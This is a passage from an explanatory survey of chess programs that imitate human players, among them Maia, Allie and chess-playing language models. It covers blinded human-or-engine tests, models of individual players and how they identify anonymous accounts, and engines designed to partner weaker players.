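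Allie 2.0 is poorly documented. The original project's code page, by ippolito-cmu, links to the new version's code and describes it as faster, with "significantly better performance", but gives no figures. No paper about Allie 2.0 appears to have been published, so its parameter count and results rest on Marcus's account.

### Good predictions and bad games

In these grades, the best predictor scores worst for playing at the right strength. Marcus shows how this can happen with an extreme case, in which a model gives 95% to the right move and 5% to a bizarre blunder at every turn. If people always play the right move, the model's top choice is always correct and its perplexity is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is almost perfect. But if it samples its moves, it will make an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 gross blunders in a 40-move game. Its chance of avoiding them all is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

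Much smaller flaws can spoil a game. Maia-3 gave the human's move a probability of 27.6% on the blitz positions. Suppose a model with the same figure shifted 2% of its probability in every position to absurd moves that people never play, taking it proportionally from the other moves. Its top choice, and therefore its accuracy, would stay the same. The probability of the human's move would fall to 27.0%, a change as large as the gap between the best and worst of Marcus's three models. Yet a program that sampled its moves from these probabilities would play at least one absurd move in 55% of its 40-move games.

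A lower temperature reduces this problem. At a temperature of 0.5, the 5% blunder in Marcus's example becomes a 0.28% blunder, and about nine games in ten have none. But as in the earlier example of six errors, a lower temperature also suppresses human mistakes. Neither temperature nor accuracy distinguishes an absurd blunder from a human one, so a developer has to play complete games, or at least grade sampled moves as Dziwniel and Lu did.

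With the clock as an input, moves sampled from their model's probabilities came within 0.2 percentage points of the human blunder rate. *Otter* says that models trained to imitate people inevitably predict too few blunders, because each particular blunder is rare. This is true of a model's top choice but need not be true of its probabilities.

### Blinded tests with human players

A more direct test of human-likeness is to have people play without knowing whether their opponent is a person or a program. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1948 was an early test of this kind. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) recounts that he chose chess, two years before the version played by conversation, because the contestants could pass their moves to each other as text. The judge was also the opponent, and the human contestant had to be "a rather poor" player.

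Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, ran a test of this kind at Delft University of Technology. Each of 24 players had eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents. The opponents were a person, the Maia network trained on players rated around 1100, Stockfish at Skill Level 4 and Stockfish at full strength. Every game began from a different, roughly equal position after nine moves by each side. The experimenter entered all the opponents' moves by hand, one every ten seconds, so that thinking time gave nothing away. After each game, the participants said whether they had faced a human or an engine:

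| Opponent | Games in which players said "human" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 of 48 | 71% |
| Maia | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Stockfish, Skill Level 4 | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 of 48 | 25% |

Players took Maia for a human almost exactly as often as they took a real human for one. But with 48 games each, the true rates could differ by up to about 18 percentage points in either direction.

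The opponents' unequal strength is a bigger problem. The human opponent had a rating equivalent to about 1136 on Lichess, and Maia imitated players of about that level. The participants averaged 1564, and they mostly beat the human and Maia and mostly lost to both versions of Stockfish. A participant who ignored style and answered "human" after every win would have produced much the same table. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeating the test with opponents of equal strength.

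The players had to think aloud during the games, and their comments are better evidence about style. They used words such as "strange", "weird" and "random" most often against the weakened Stockfish. They made fewer of these remarks against full-strength Stockfish, which beat them more heavily, so losing cannot be the only reason for them. This supports the earlier complaint that an engine with random errors makes the wrong kind of mistake.

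Individual mistakes were poor clues, though. Many players said a missed tactic was a sign of a human opponent, but some who mistook the human for an engine cited simple mistakes, which they thought came from a program on a low setting. Experience may not help much either. Stronger participants recognized full-strength Stockfish more often but were also fooled by Maia more often, though with only 24 people both tendencies could be due to chance.

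Two other blinded tests add little. *Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, an article on Chess.com, describes anonymous blitz games in which the organizer relayed moves between Maia and its opponents by hand. It concludes that Maia played like a person, as promised, but the relaying must have disturbed the timing. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that their model, which connects a language model to one of Leela's networks, passed as human in most trials. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how often real people would pass in the same test, since they passed in only 71% of the Delft games.

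There seems to be no published blinded test of Maia-3, Allie 2.0, Chessbook-1 or the clock-aware networks. The survey by Zhang and colleagues on the original Allie was not blinded, and Dziwniel and Lu leave a blinded study for future work. Repeating the Delft design would miss much of what is new in these models. A bot that has five minutes and spends ten seconds on every move runs out of time after 30 moves without ever speeding up, so it cannot reveal that it is a bot by how it plays in a time scramble. A fair test of the newest bots would have to let each one choose its own pace.

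## Language models and imitators that outplay their teachers

Lichess stores its games as text in a format called PGN, which records moves like this: "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". A language model learns to continue text, so it can learn to write the next move in a game record. To play against such a model, a program gives it the moves so far, takes the move it writes, adds the opponent's reply and runs it again. Allie works similarly, but its vocabulary consists of whole moves, while an ordinary language model writes single characters or fragments of words.

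Nobody has to tell such a model the rules. Suppose a record breaks off after "12.N". The next character depends on which squares White's knights can reach, and the record never lists where the knights stand. The model can predict well only if it infers their positions from the earlier moves. It also learns to play fairly well, because the people in the records were trying to win. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess as a test of how well language models keep track of a situation the text doesn't state. If the notation writes each move as a starting square and a destination, a prompt that stops after the starting square makes the model predict where that piece will go.

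### GPT-3.5 and human moves

An early example is GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues, the developers of Allie, gave it the records of their test games, and it predicted 53.7% of the human moves, more than Maia but fewer than Allie. As far as they knew, OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for chess. But it was much larger than Allie, and its training text may have included far more games, perhaps even some of the test games, which came from a public database.

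Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, tested it again, with the players' ratings and the time control at the top of each record. The table gives move-matching accuracy on three sets of human games:

| Model | Allie's blitz games | Sample of Maia's games | Maia-2's rapid games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, policy alone | 56.4% | 57.3% | 56.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.0% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| Maia-2, blitz version | 52.3% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
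| Maia, nearest network | 50.4% | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| Leela's BT4 network | 41.3% | 42.6% | 40.8% |

BT4 plays very strongly even without search, but it learned from engine games and predicts human moves least accurately. These tests counted only each model's preferred move, so they do not show whether GPT-3.5 would make human-like mistakes if it sampled its moves. Zhang and colleagues could not use the same method on GPT-4 because OpenAI offered it only as a chat model, which answers a user instead of continuing a text.

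### The board and the players' skill inside a small model

Outsiders cannot examine the calculations inside GPT-3.5. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small model that could be examined. This 50-million-parameter model learned to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against Stockfish at Skill Level 0. Memorized games cannot explain these results, since by the tenth turn, all 100 games in a random sample differed from every game in the training data.

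Karvonen then fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, to the model's internal numbers, much as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero. The probes identified what stood on a square (one of 12 kinds of piece, or nothing) with 99.6% accuracy. On a network with random parameters they still reached 74.7%, because so many squares are empty. Another probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. The model never received any ratings, so it must have estimated the players' skill from their moves.

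To check that the model uses this information, Karvonen also edited its internal numbers. In one experiment, Karvonen chose a piece that the model was about to move and erased it from the model's internal board, leaving the game record unchanged. After the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 40.5% before.

For skill, Karvonen averaged the internal numbers over 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games and took the difference. Adding this difference during play raises the model's estimate of the players' skill, and subtracting it lowers the estimate. The model's scores against Stockfish at Skill Level 0, over 5,000 games for each setting, were:

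| Start of the game | Skill signal lowered | Unchanged | Skill signal raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

After 20 random moves, a game looks like the work of very weak players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. A model that predicts the likeliest continuation will then keep playing badly. Raising the skill signal made the model score 2.6 times as much without further training, so it had played badly partly because it was predicting weak players' moves, not just because it couldn't find better ones. Raising the signal helped little in normal games. Karvonen suggests that this is because the training games had an average rating of 1690, already above the model's own ability.

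### Stronger than everyone in the training games

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether an imitator can surpass all the players it imitates. They trained 50-million-parameter models, based on Karvonen's code, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They limited each model to games by players below a certain rating and did not give it the players' ratings. The models, called ChessFormer, are unrelated to Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer.

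To rate the models, the team had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. They had estimated those levels' Lichess ratings from games against the Maia bots. If a model failed to write a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the results were:

| Highest rating in the training games | Model's approximate rating | Above the cap? |
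|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1450–1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | No clear gain over 1500 | No |

At temperature 1, no model exceeded its cap. The ratings are rough because they compare these models with human players on Lichess only indirectly, through two sets of programs, but this imprecision is unlikely to explain an excess of 450 points.

### How a vote can beat the voters

Suppose the training games come from k players in equal shares, and let f₁ to f_k be their policies. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model learns the average policy,

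f̄ = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k)/k.

Let R(f) be the average quality of the moves that a policy plays. If the model samples at temperature 1, it plays each player's moves 1/k of the time, so

R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(f_k))/k.

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the model cannot be better than the best player.

Lowering the temperature can let a model outplay every player it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that this happens at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the model would outplay them all by always choosing its most probable move. In one of their two examples, a single player knows the best move in every position but sometimes plays a random one. In the other, several players are each perfect in one kind of position and move at random in the rest, and the test includes at least two of these kinds.

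The mechanism works like a vote, in which each player's policy divides one vote among the legal moves. In this invented example, two players both usually go wrong, but in different ways:

| Who chooses | Best move | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model playing its most probable move | 100% | 0% | 0% |

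The best move wins with 40% of the vote because the other 60% is split among different errors, none of which gets as many votes.

The theorem assumes that every player faces the same positions, but in real chess almost every position is new after about move 15, so the network has to combine votes from similar positions. To see how much this helped, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 100 games between the model with the cap of 1000 and Stockfish. Compared with sampling at temperature 1, the low temperature raised the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of this gain came from fairly large improvements in a few positions. The share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%, so the model still made many mistakes.

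### Errors that survive the vote

If both players in the example preferred error A, the model would give it 60% and, at a low temperature, play it every time. It would be worse than either player, since each finds the best move 40% of the time. A low temperature favours common moves, whether they are good or bad. This is how the tempting b6 in the earlier Maia example became the prediction for weaker players.

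Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think something similar explains the failure at 1500. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes more random errors, but a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000. In support, they found that in positions that had occurred more than 100 times, players' choices varied most in the games below 1000 and least in the games below 1500.

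This evidence is fairly weak. Positions that occur that often come mostly from openings and endgames, and a smaller variety of moves does not prove that players share the same errors. The network may also have been unable to play much better than 1500 regardless of which games it was trained on. Karvonen's model had the same number of parameters and, by Karvonen's account, remained weaker than the players in its training games. Training a larger network on the games below 1500 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

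The Maia bots' Lichess ratings also fit this pattern. The weaker bots are rated above the players they learned from, but the strongest one is not. A vote removes many of the random mistakes that hold weak players back, but it cannot supply the calculation that strong players depend on.

### One network, two ways to play

The same parameters can produce two different opponents. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the spread of human choices, including the rare blunders. Always playing the most probable move makes the network stronger than many of the people it learned from, and also matches individual human moves more often, as in the earlier example where 40% of players find the best move. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured only strength, so they don't show how human their models would seem to an opponent at either setting.

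Changing the temperature alters a model's strength only within a limited range, and Allie still fell well short of players rated 2500 when it always chose its most probable move. A model trained on human games gives little probability to a brilliant move that hardly anyone plays, and a lower temperature makes that move even rarer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore say that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call the improvement from lower temperature "skill denoising" and list it as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources.

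### A language model with Stockfish as its teacher

A vote can correct little when the teacher makes very few mistakes. In *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write the move that Stockfish ranked best in a given position. The model remained far weaker than Stockfish. With up to ten attempts to produce a legal move, it scored 66% against Stockfish at Skill Level 0 but only 30.5% at Skill Level 2.

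The model's reported rating of 1788 looks too high. The paper puts Skill Level 2 at 1570 to 1720, and the model's score of 30.5% against it implies a rating 143 points lower, or about 1430 to 1580. The results against levels 0 and 1 imply ratings between about 1470 and 1630. The model has a better teacher than the ChessFormer models and about 60 times as many parameters, but it does not seem to be much stronger.

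### Queen and its borrowed board network

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), from Princeton, describes Queen, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. Queen chooses a move and explains it in English, without a search program. Its rating of 2697 is close to the Lichess blitz rating of a typical grandmaster (2730).

Queen joins two existing networks. A Leela network called BT5 reads the board, and SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, writes the text. Between them, Bhaskar and colleagues added attention layers through which the language model can draw on Leela's numbers for each square. Training had three stages:

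1. The new layers learned to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check, or what stands on a file after a given series of up to eight moves. Both original networks stayed fixed.
2. The model learned the format of an explanation from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models. At this point it had a rating of 1782.
3. In seven further rounds, the model proposed three moves and analysed the position after each. Another language model combined the three analyses into an explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish added a good move when all three proposals were bad, and rejected explanations that made the recommended line worse.

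The last stage resembles AlphaZero's training, with written analysis in place of visit counts. It raised the rating from 1782 to 2697.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the importance of the Leela network by replacing it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They did this at the end of the second stage of training, and the rating fell from 1782 to 514. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) says that removing the engine lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, but it gets this figure by subtracting 514 from 2697, a rating from a different stage of training. The 514 is also probably the lowest rating the test can give, since another model in the same study has that rating and lost all 32 of its games.

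The model also fell to 514 when it kept the Leela network but skipped the questions about the board. It then avoided a mistake on the first move in only 1.3% of tactical puzzles, compared with 9.7% without the Leela network and 73.9% with both the network and the questions. So Queen needs Leela's chess knowledge, and its language model needs training to use it.

The language model adds explanations but apparently no strength. Novaknown gives the Leela network's own rating in the study as 2987, 290 points above Queen's. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words. They also point out that Queen chose a different move from Leela in 54% of 1,000 positions. But each of those positions had at least five moves of nearly equal value, so the different choices had little effect on the quality of play and are not evidence of a separate source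 of strength.

Queen outplays one of its teachers, GPT-5.6-Sol, by 626 points, but Sol's examples were not essential. A version that started from explanations built with Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation was stronger than the one that started from Sol's examples at all four stages for which Bhaskar and colleagues give ratings. At the last stage, the ratings were 2497 and 2346.

All these ratings are uncertain because each is based on 32 games against eight engine settings. Luck could easily move Queen's rating by 70 or 80 points. That may be enough to explain the rating's drop from 2539 to 2434 during training, but not its total gain of 915 points.

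Siu and Istead used a very similar combination to imitate people. Their model, UniMaia, keeps Leela's BT4 network fixed and adds trainable layers that respond to a written description of the game, such as the players' ratings and the opening. After training on human moves, these layers raised BT4's match with human play on Allie's blitz games from 41.3% to 55.5%. A strong board network can therefore support either strong play or imitation, depending on what the added parts learn. The fixed network still has some influence, though, and UniMaia starts to play more strongly again when the description gives a rating far below those in the training games.

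### General-purpose models in 2026

Bhaskar and colleagues also rated three general-purpose models, all set to reason at length before moving:

| Model | Rating on the study's Lichess scale | First move not a mistake, tactical puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% |
| Queen, for comparison | 2697 | 91.6% |

Gemini and Sol played 32 games each, so their order could be due to chance. More games would have been expensive, since a game with Sol often cost over $15. Both are well above the average Lichess player but below the typical FIDE Master, who has a Lichess rating of about 2470. FIDE Master is two titles below grandmaster.

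*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) says that even the best reasoning models play far below expert humans, but it relies on studies from 2025. The new ratings suggest that the gap has narrowed, though masters are still far ahead. In *Game Arena* (2026), where language models play one another, Gemini 3 Pro Preview is rated 1325 and Grok 4 is rated 773. Those ratings come from the project's own pool and cannot be compared with Lichess ratings. The models differ mainly after the opening, when the weaker ones steadily lose ground.

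None of these results measures how human the models' moves are. Siu and Istead still used GPT-3.5 for their comparison with human games, because an observation from 2023 suggested that newer GPT models often made illegal moves. That may not be true of Sol, since a model that often made illegal moves would be unlikely to reach a rating above 2000. If Sol's long reasoning helps it avoid common mistakes, it could well match club players' moves less often than GPT-3.5 did, even though it has presumably read many of their games.

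## Models of a single player and engines that partner a weaker one

In a given position, Maia-3 predicts the same moves for any two players with the same rating, even if one attacks at every opportunity and the other exchanges pieces and waits. A model fitted to one player's games could predict that player's moves, and a teacher could use it to find the mistakes the player keeps making.

### Fitting Maia to one person

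McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fine-tuned Maia for individual Lichess players by continuing its training on each player's blitz games. They started every model from Maia 1900, since the choice of starting network made little difference, and trained all of its layers. They had expected individual differences to be too faint to help.

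The table compares the fine-tuned networks with the Maia network closest to each player's rating. Each row covers different players, and the test leaves out each side's first five moves.

| Games the player had played | Nearest Maia | Fine-tuned Maia | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | 4.0 |
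| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | 4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | 5.2 |

Fine-tuning on only 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the network learned accidental features of those games. With enough games, fine-tuning improved predictions of both good moves and serious blunders. Early attempts to model grandmasters improved predictions less.

Few people have played enough games for this to work. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours. The paper's method, Maia4All, needs about 20 games.

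### Twenty games instead of thousands

Maia4All replaces Maia-2's list of numbers for each rating band with one for each person, in three steps:

1. Tang and colleagues chose very active players from all 11 rating bands as prototypes. They gave each prototype a list and continued training Maia-2 on these players' games, so that the network learned to respond to differences between individuals.
2. A second network learned to recognize which prototype had played a given set of moves. For a new player, it finds the most similar prototypes and blends their lists.
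3. Further training adjusts the new player's list and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

They tested this on 110 new players, using about 20 games from each:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 51.5% |
| Maia-2 with a personal list, no prototypes | 51.9% |
| Maia4All, starting from the rating band's list | 52.5% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% |

The gain over Maia-2 is about 1.8 points, the same as fine-tuning Maia achieved with 5,000 games. Tang and colleagues therefore call their method 250 times more data-efficient, although the two studies used different players and base models. Maia4All improves only slowly with more games. Its accuracy was 53.7% with 500 games per player, whereas fine-tuning a whole network kept improving up to 40,000 games. A short list of numbers can be fitted with little data, but it probably can't capture everything that distinguishes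 one player from another.

### Recognizing players by their moves

Personal models can also identify an unknown player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran 400 of them over the same set of games and named the player whose model predicted the most moves. With 100 complete games, this method was right 98% of the time. It was still right 95% of the time without the first five moves by each side, but only 55% without the first fifteen.

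A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy is enough to pick out a player's model from 400, because it adds up over many moves. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of the player's moves and each wrong one predicts 50%. Over 3,000 moves, or roughly 100 games, the right model gets about 1,650 right and a wrong one about 1,500, while luck typically shifts each total by only 27. Over 300 moves, the totals are 165 and 150 and luck shifts each by about 9, so one of the 399 wrong models may well come out ahead.

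The researchers also derived a guarantee. If a wrong model is right with probability p and the right one with probability p(1 + ε), then

m > (24/ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ))

moves are enough to identify one of n players with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that p is at least 0.5 and that each prediction is independent of the others. In the example, ε is 0.1, so a 90% chance of success among 400 players requires about 19,900 moves. The experiments needed far fewer, because the formula is a cautious bound.

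Training a separate model for every candidate takes a lot of computation. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead adapted a method for recognizing voices. A single network turns each game into 512 numbers, and the average over a person's games serves as their signature. Training makes these numbers more similar for games by the same player and less similar for games by different players. To identify someone, the program compares the signature from 100 of their games with each candidate's signature, also from 100 games, and picks the closest. It can identify people whose games weren't used in training.

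As a check, they tried a much simpler method that counts only the player's first five moves in the part of the game provided:

| Candidates | Part of the game | Network | Five moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,844 active amateurs | All of it | 98% | 93% |
| 2,844 active amateurs | From move 15 | 86% | 24% |
| 41,184 amateurs | From move 15 | 54% | 8% |
| 2,157 top players | From move 15 | 31% | 4% |

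The 98% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because people repeat their favourite openings and the simple method does nearly as well. The results from move 15 are better evidence of how people play in new positions. Even 54% is high with 41,184 candidates, since a random guess would almost never be right.

Starting at move 15 doesn't completely remove the influence of the opening. An opening affects where the pawns and pieces stand for many moves, and signatures from the later moves still grouped players by their favourite first move. A version of the network trained only on moves from 15 onwards identified 39% of players in a pool of 232, compared with 99% for the main version. The network therefore probably recognizes players partly by the kind of position they tend to reach, as well as by what they do there.

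### Style at a fixed rating

To check whether the network was identifying players partly by their strength, McIlroy-Young and colleagues repeated the test within rating bands 100 points wide, again from move 15. Accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 100%. It was 92.5% in the largest band, which contained 522 players rated 1900 to 1999. If the network had relied on strength alone, it would have done little better there than guessing, which would be right about 0.2% of the time.

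Whether these differences count as style depends on what "style" means. *Mixture of Masters* separates broad styles, such as "attacking" or "positional", from the identity of a particular player, and reports that chess experts disagree about whether style exists. A network can tell 522 players apart even if they don't fall into these categories.

Carlson tried to separate individual preferences from strength more directly. His model starts from Maia-3, which takes the players' ratings as input, and adds a list of 32 numbers for each player. Since the ratings already account for much of a player's strength, the list should mostly record other things. To check this, he fitted a formula to estimate players' ratings from their lists. It explained only 12% of the variation in ratings among club players and 16% among players rated above 2500.

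The lists improved the predictions only slightly. Carlson measured this by the average of −log p(human's move), the quantity behind perplexity. It fell by 1.1% for club players, with the largest gains among the weakest. For players above 2500 it fell by 0.4% while accuracy stayed at 62.8%, so accuracy can miss small changes. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) also criticizes accuracy, because it misses the natural variability of human choices. Most of Carlson's gains came in the opening, and they disappeared when players had under ten seconds left. In Go, similar lists didn't help.

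By Carlson's measure, Maia4All's improvement from 20 games was about 3.5%, three times as large. But Maia-2 receives only a rating band and the current position, so a personal list can add more to it. Some of what the list adds may be information about the player's strength. When Carlson adopted Maia4All's idea and started new players from averages of similarly rated ones, the lists helped immediately, but the share of rating variation they explained rose from 12% to 48%.

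These small gains are compatible with near-perfect identification because a preference that changes one move in fifty hardly affects the average prediction but becomes noticeable over 100 games.

### Anonymous accounts

Many keen players have more than one account, sometimes to try out openings in secret. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that their method could link such accounts and reveal who owns them. Changing openings offers some protection. When the researchers split a player's games as White into those that began with 1.e4 and those that began with 1.d4, the two signatures were on average as far apart as those of different people. But few players would want to give up their usual openings for privacy.

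The researchers chose chess partly because exposure usually does little harm there, and they note that similar methods could work on more sensitive records, such as those of driving behaviour or mobile phone movements. Personal models also raise the concern that somebody could practise against a copy of an opponent without the opponent's knowledge.

### Two ways to share a side

A model of a weaker player can also help a strong engine work with a weaker partner. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two team formats. In the tag team, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong engine or its weaker partner plays it, and the two can't consult. In hand and brain, which people also play, the engine is the "brain" and names a type of piece, and the partner is the "hand" and chooses a move with a piece of that type.

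The weaker partner in the main tests was Maia 1100. The opposing team consisted of Leela, with a search of 1,500 positions per move, and another copy of Maia 1100. Leela's search assumes that strong play will follow, whoever actually makes the next move. Hamade and colleagues built three engines that take the weaker players into account:

- **Tree** runs Leela's kind of search with Maia's network, so it mostly explores moves that Maia would consider.
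- **Expector** uses models of the other players to calculate its team's average chance of winning. In the tag team it averages over the four possible results of the next two coin tosses. In hand and brain it averages over the moves its partner is likely to make with each type of piece. Leela evaluates the resulting positions.
- **Attuned** is Leela after further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia. It learned from games in which a weak player made some of the moves.

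The table gives each engine's score with Maia 1100 as its partner, and then its score against Leela without partners:

| Engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55.0–56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0–56.0% | 12.5% or 4.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

Hamade and colleagues report two slightly different scores for Expector and Attuned in hand and brain. Attuned also has two scores in ordinary chess because the researchers trained a separate version for each format, and the tag-team version was stronger.

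All three engines did better than Leela as teammates in both formats, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. Expector scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, which corresponds to being about 315 Elo points weaker, yet its tag team performed about 120 points better than Leela's. Maia 1100 lost heavily when it took the strong engine's place, so being weak or similar to the partner wasn't enough to make an engine a good teammate.

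### Why the best move can be a bad one to leave to a partner

Suppose an engine in the tag team has two good moves. The first gives an 80% chance of winning, but only if the team finds a difficult follow-up. The engine would always find it, but its partner finds it only 20% of the time, and otherwise the chance drops to 30%. The second move gives a 72% chance and leads to a simple position, where the partner keeps that chance 90% of the time and otherwise lets it drop to 52%.

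| Engine's move | If the engine plays next | If the partner plays next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Simple | 72% | 70% | 71% |

Leela would choose the first move and Expector the second. In hand and brain, the best move might be with a knight, but naming the knight is a mistake if the partner is likely to move it to a bad square. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain, he often picks a worse move because it suits his partner better.

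The tag-team games show this trade-off between quality and simplicity. Expector's moves lowered its chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. But Expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's partner.

That second figure includes harm to the other team as well as help for its own. Hamade and colleagues tested one version of Expector that chose moves only to make the opposing Maia make mistakes and another that chose moves only to help its partner. The first scored 62.5% against Leela's team and the second 57.0%. Setting traps was the more effective half of the strategy, but it would help much less against a team with no weak player.

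Tree also relied on traps in hand and brain. Its choice of piece did not make its partner's moves better on average, but its corrections led opponents into larger mistakes than Leela's did. Leela was a surprisingly poor brain whose guidance was worth only about 70 Elo points, as Maia 1100 alone scored 40% against the team of Leela and Maia.

### Other partners

The engines worked best with the partner Hamade and colleagues had designed them for. In the tag team, the Expector designed for Maia 1100 scored 53.0% when both teams had Maia 1900 as the weaker player, while the one designed for Maia 1900 scored 65.5%. Tree did worse, and its score fell to 41.5% with the partner it wasn't designed for. It may have set traps that the stronger Maia didn't fall for.

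Expector was also tried with 23 models fine-tuned on the games of individual people. It approximated each person with the Maia network nearest to their rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead of Leela with 18 of the 23 models. A general model of players at one level can therefore stand in for a particular person, though Expector loses much of its advantage.

Even that advantage disappeared when the partner was a weakened Stockfish. Hamade and colleagues set Stockfish to the same strength as Maia 1100, but the Expector designed for Maia scored only 44.0%. An engine needs to predict which mistakes its partner will make, and it can't do that from a rating alone.

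No people took part in these games. Maia 1100 was also unusually easy for the engines to predict, because they either contained a copy of it or had trained on games with it. A human partner would be harder to predict and might learn from the engine's moves during the game.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

People can also adapt to an engine. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, all four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's new concepts got better at solving positions that illustrated them.

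Four grandmasters are a very small sample. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. Practice with this type of exercise could also have raised everyone's score, whether or not they had understood the concept. Grandmasters who are given a selected position know that there is something unusual to find. In a tournament game, they would have to notice the opportunity without being told, and then play the follow-up moves without AlphaZero's help.
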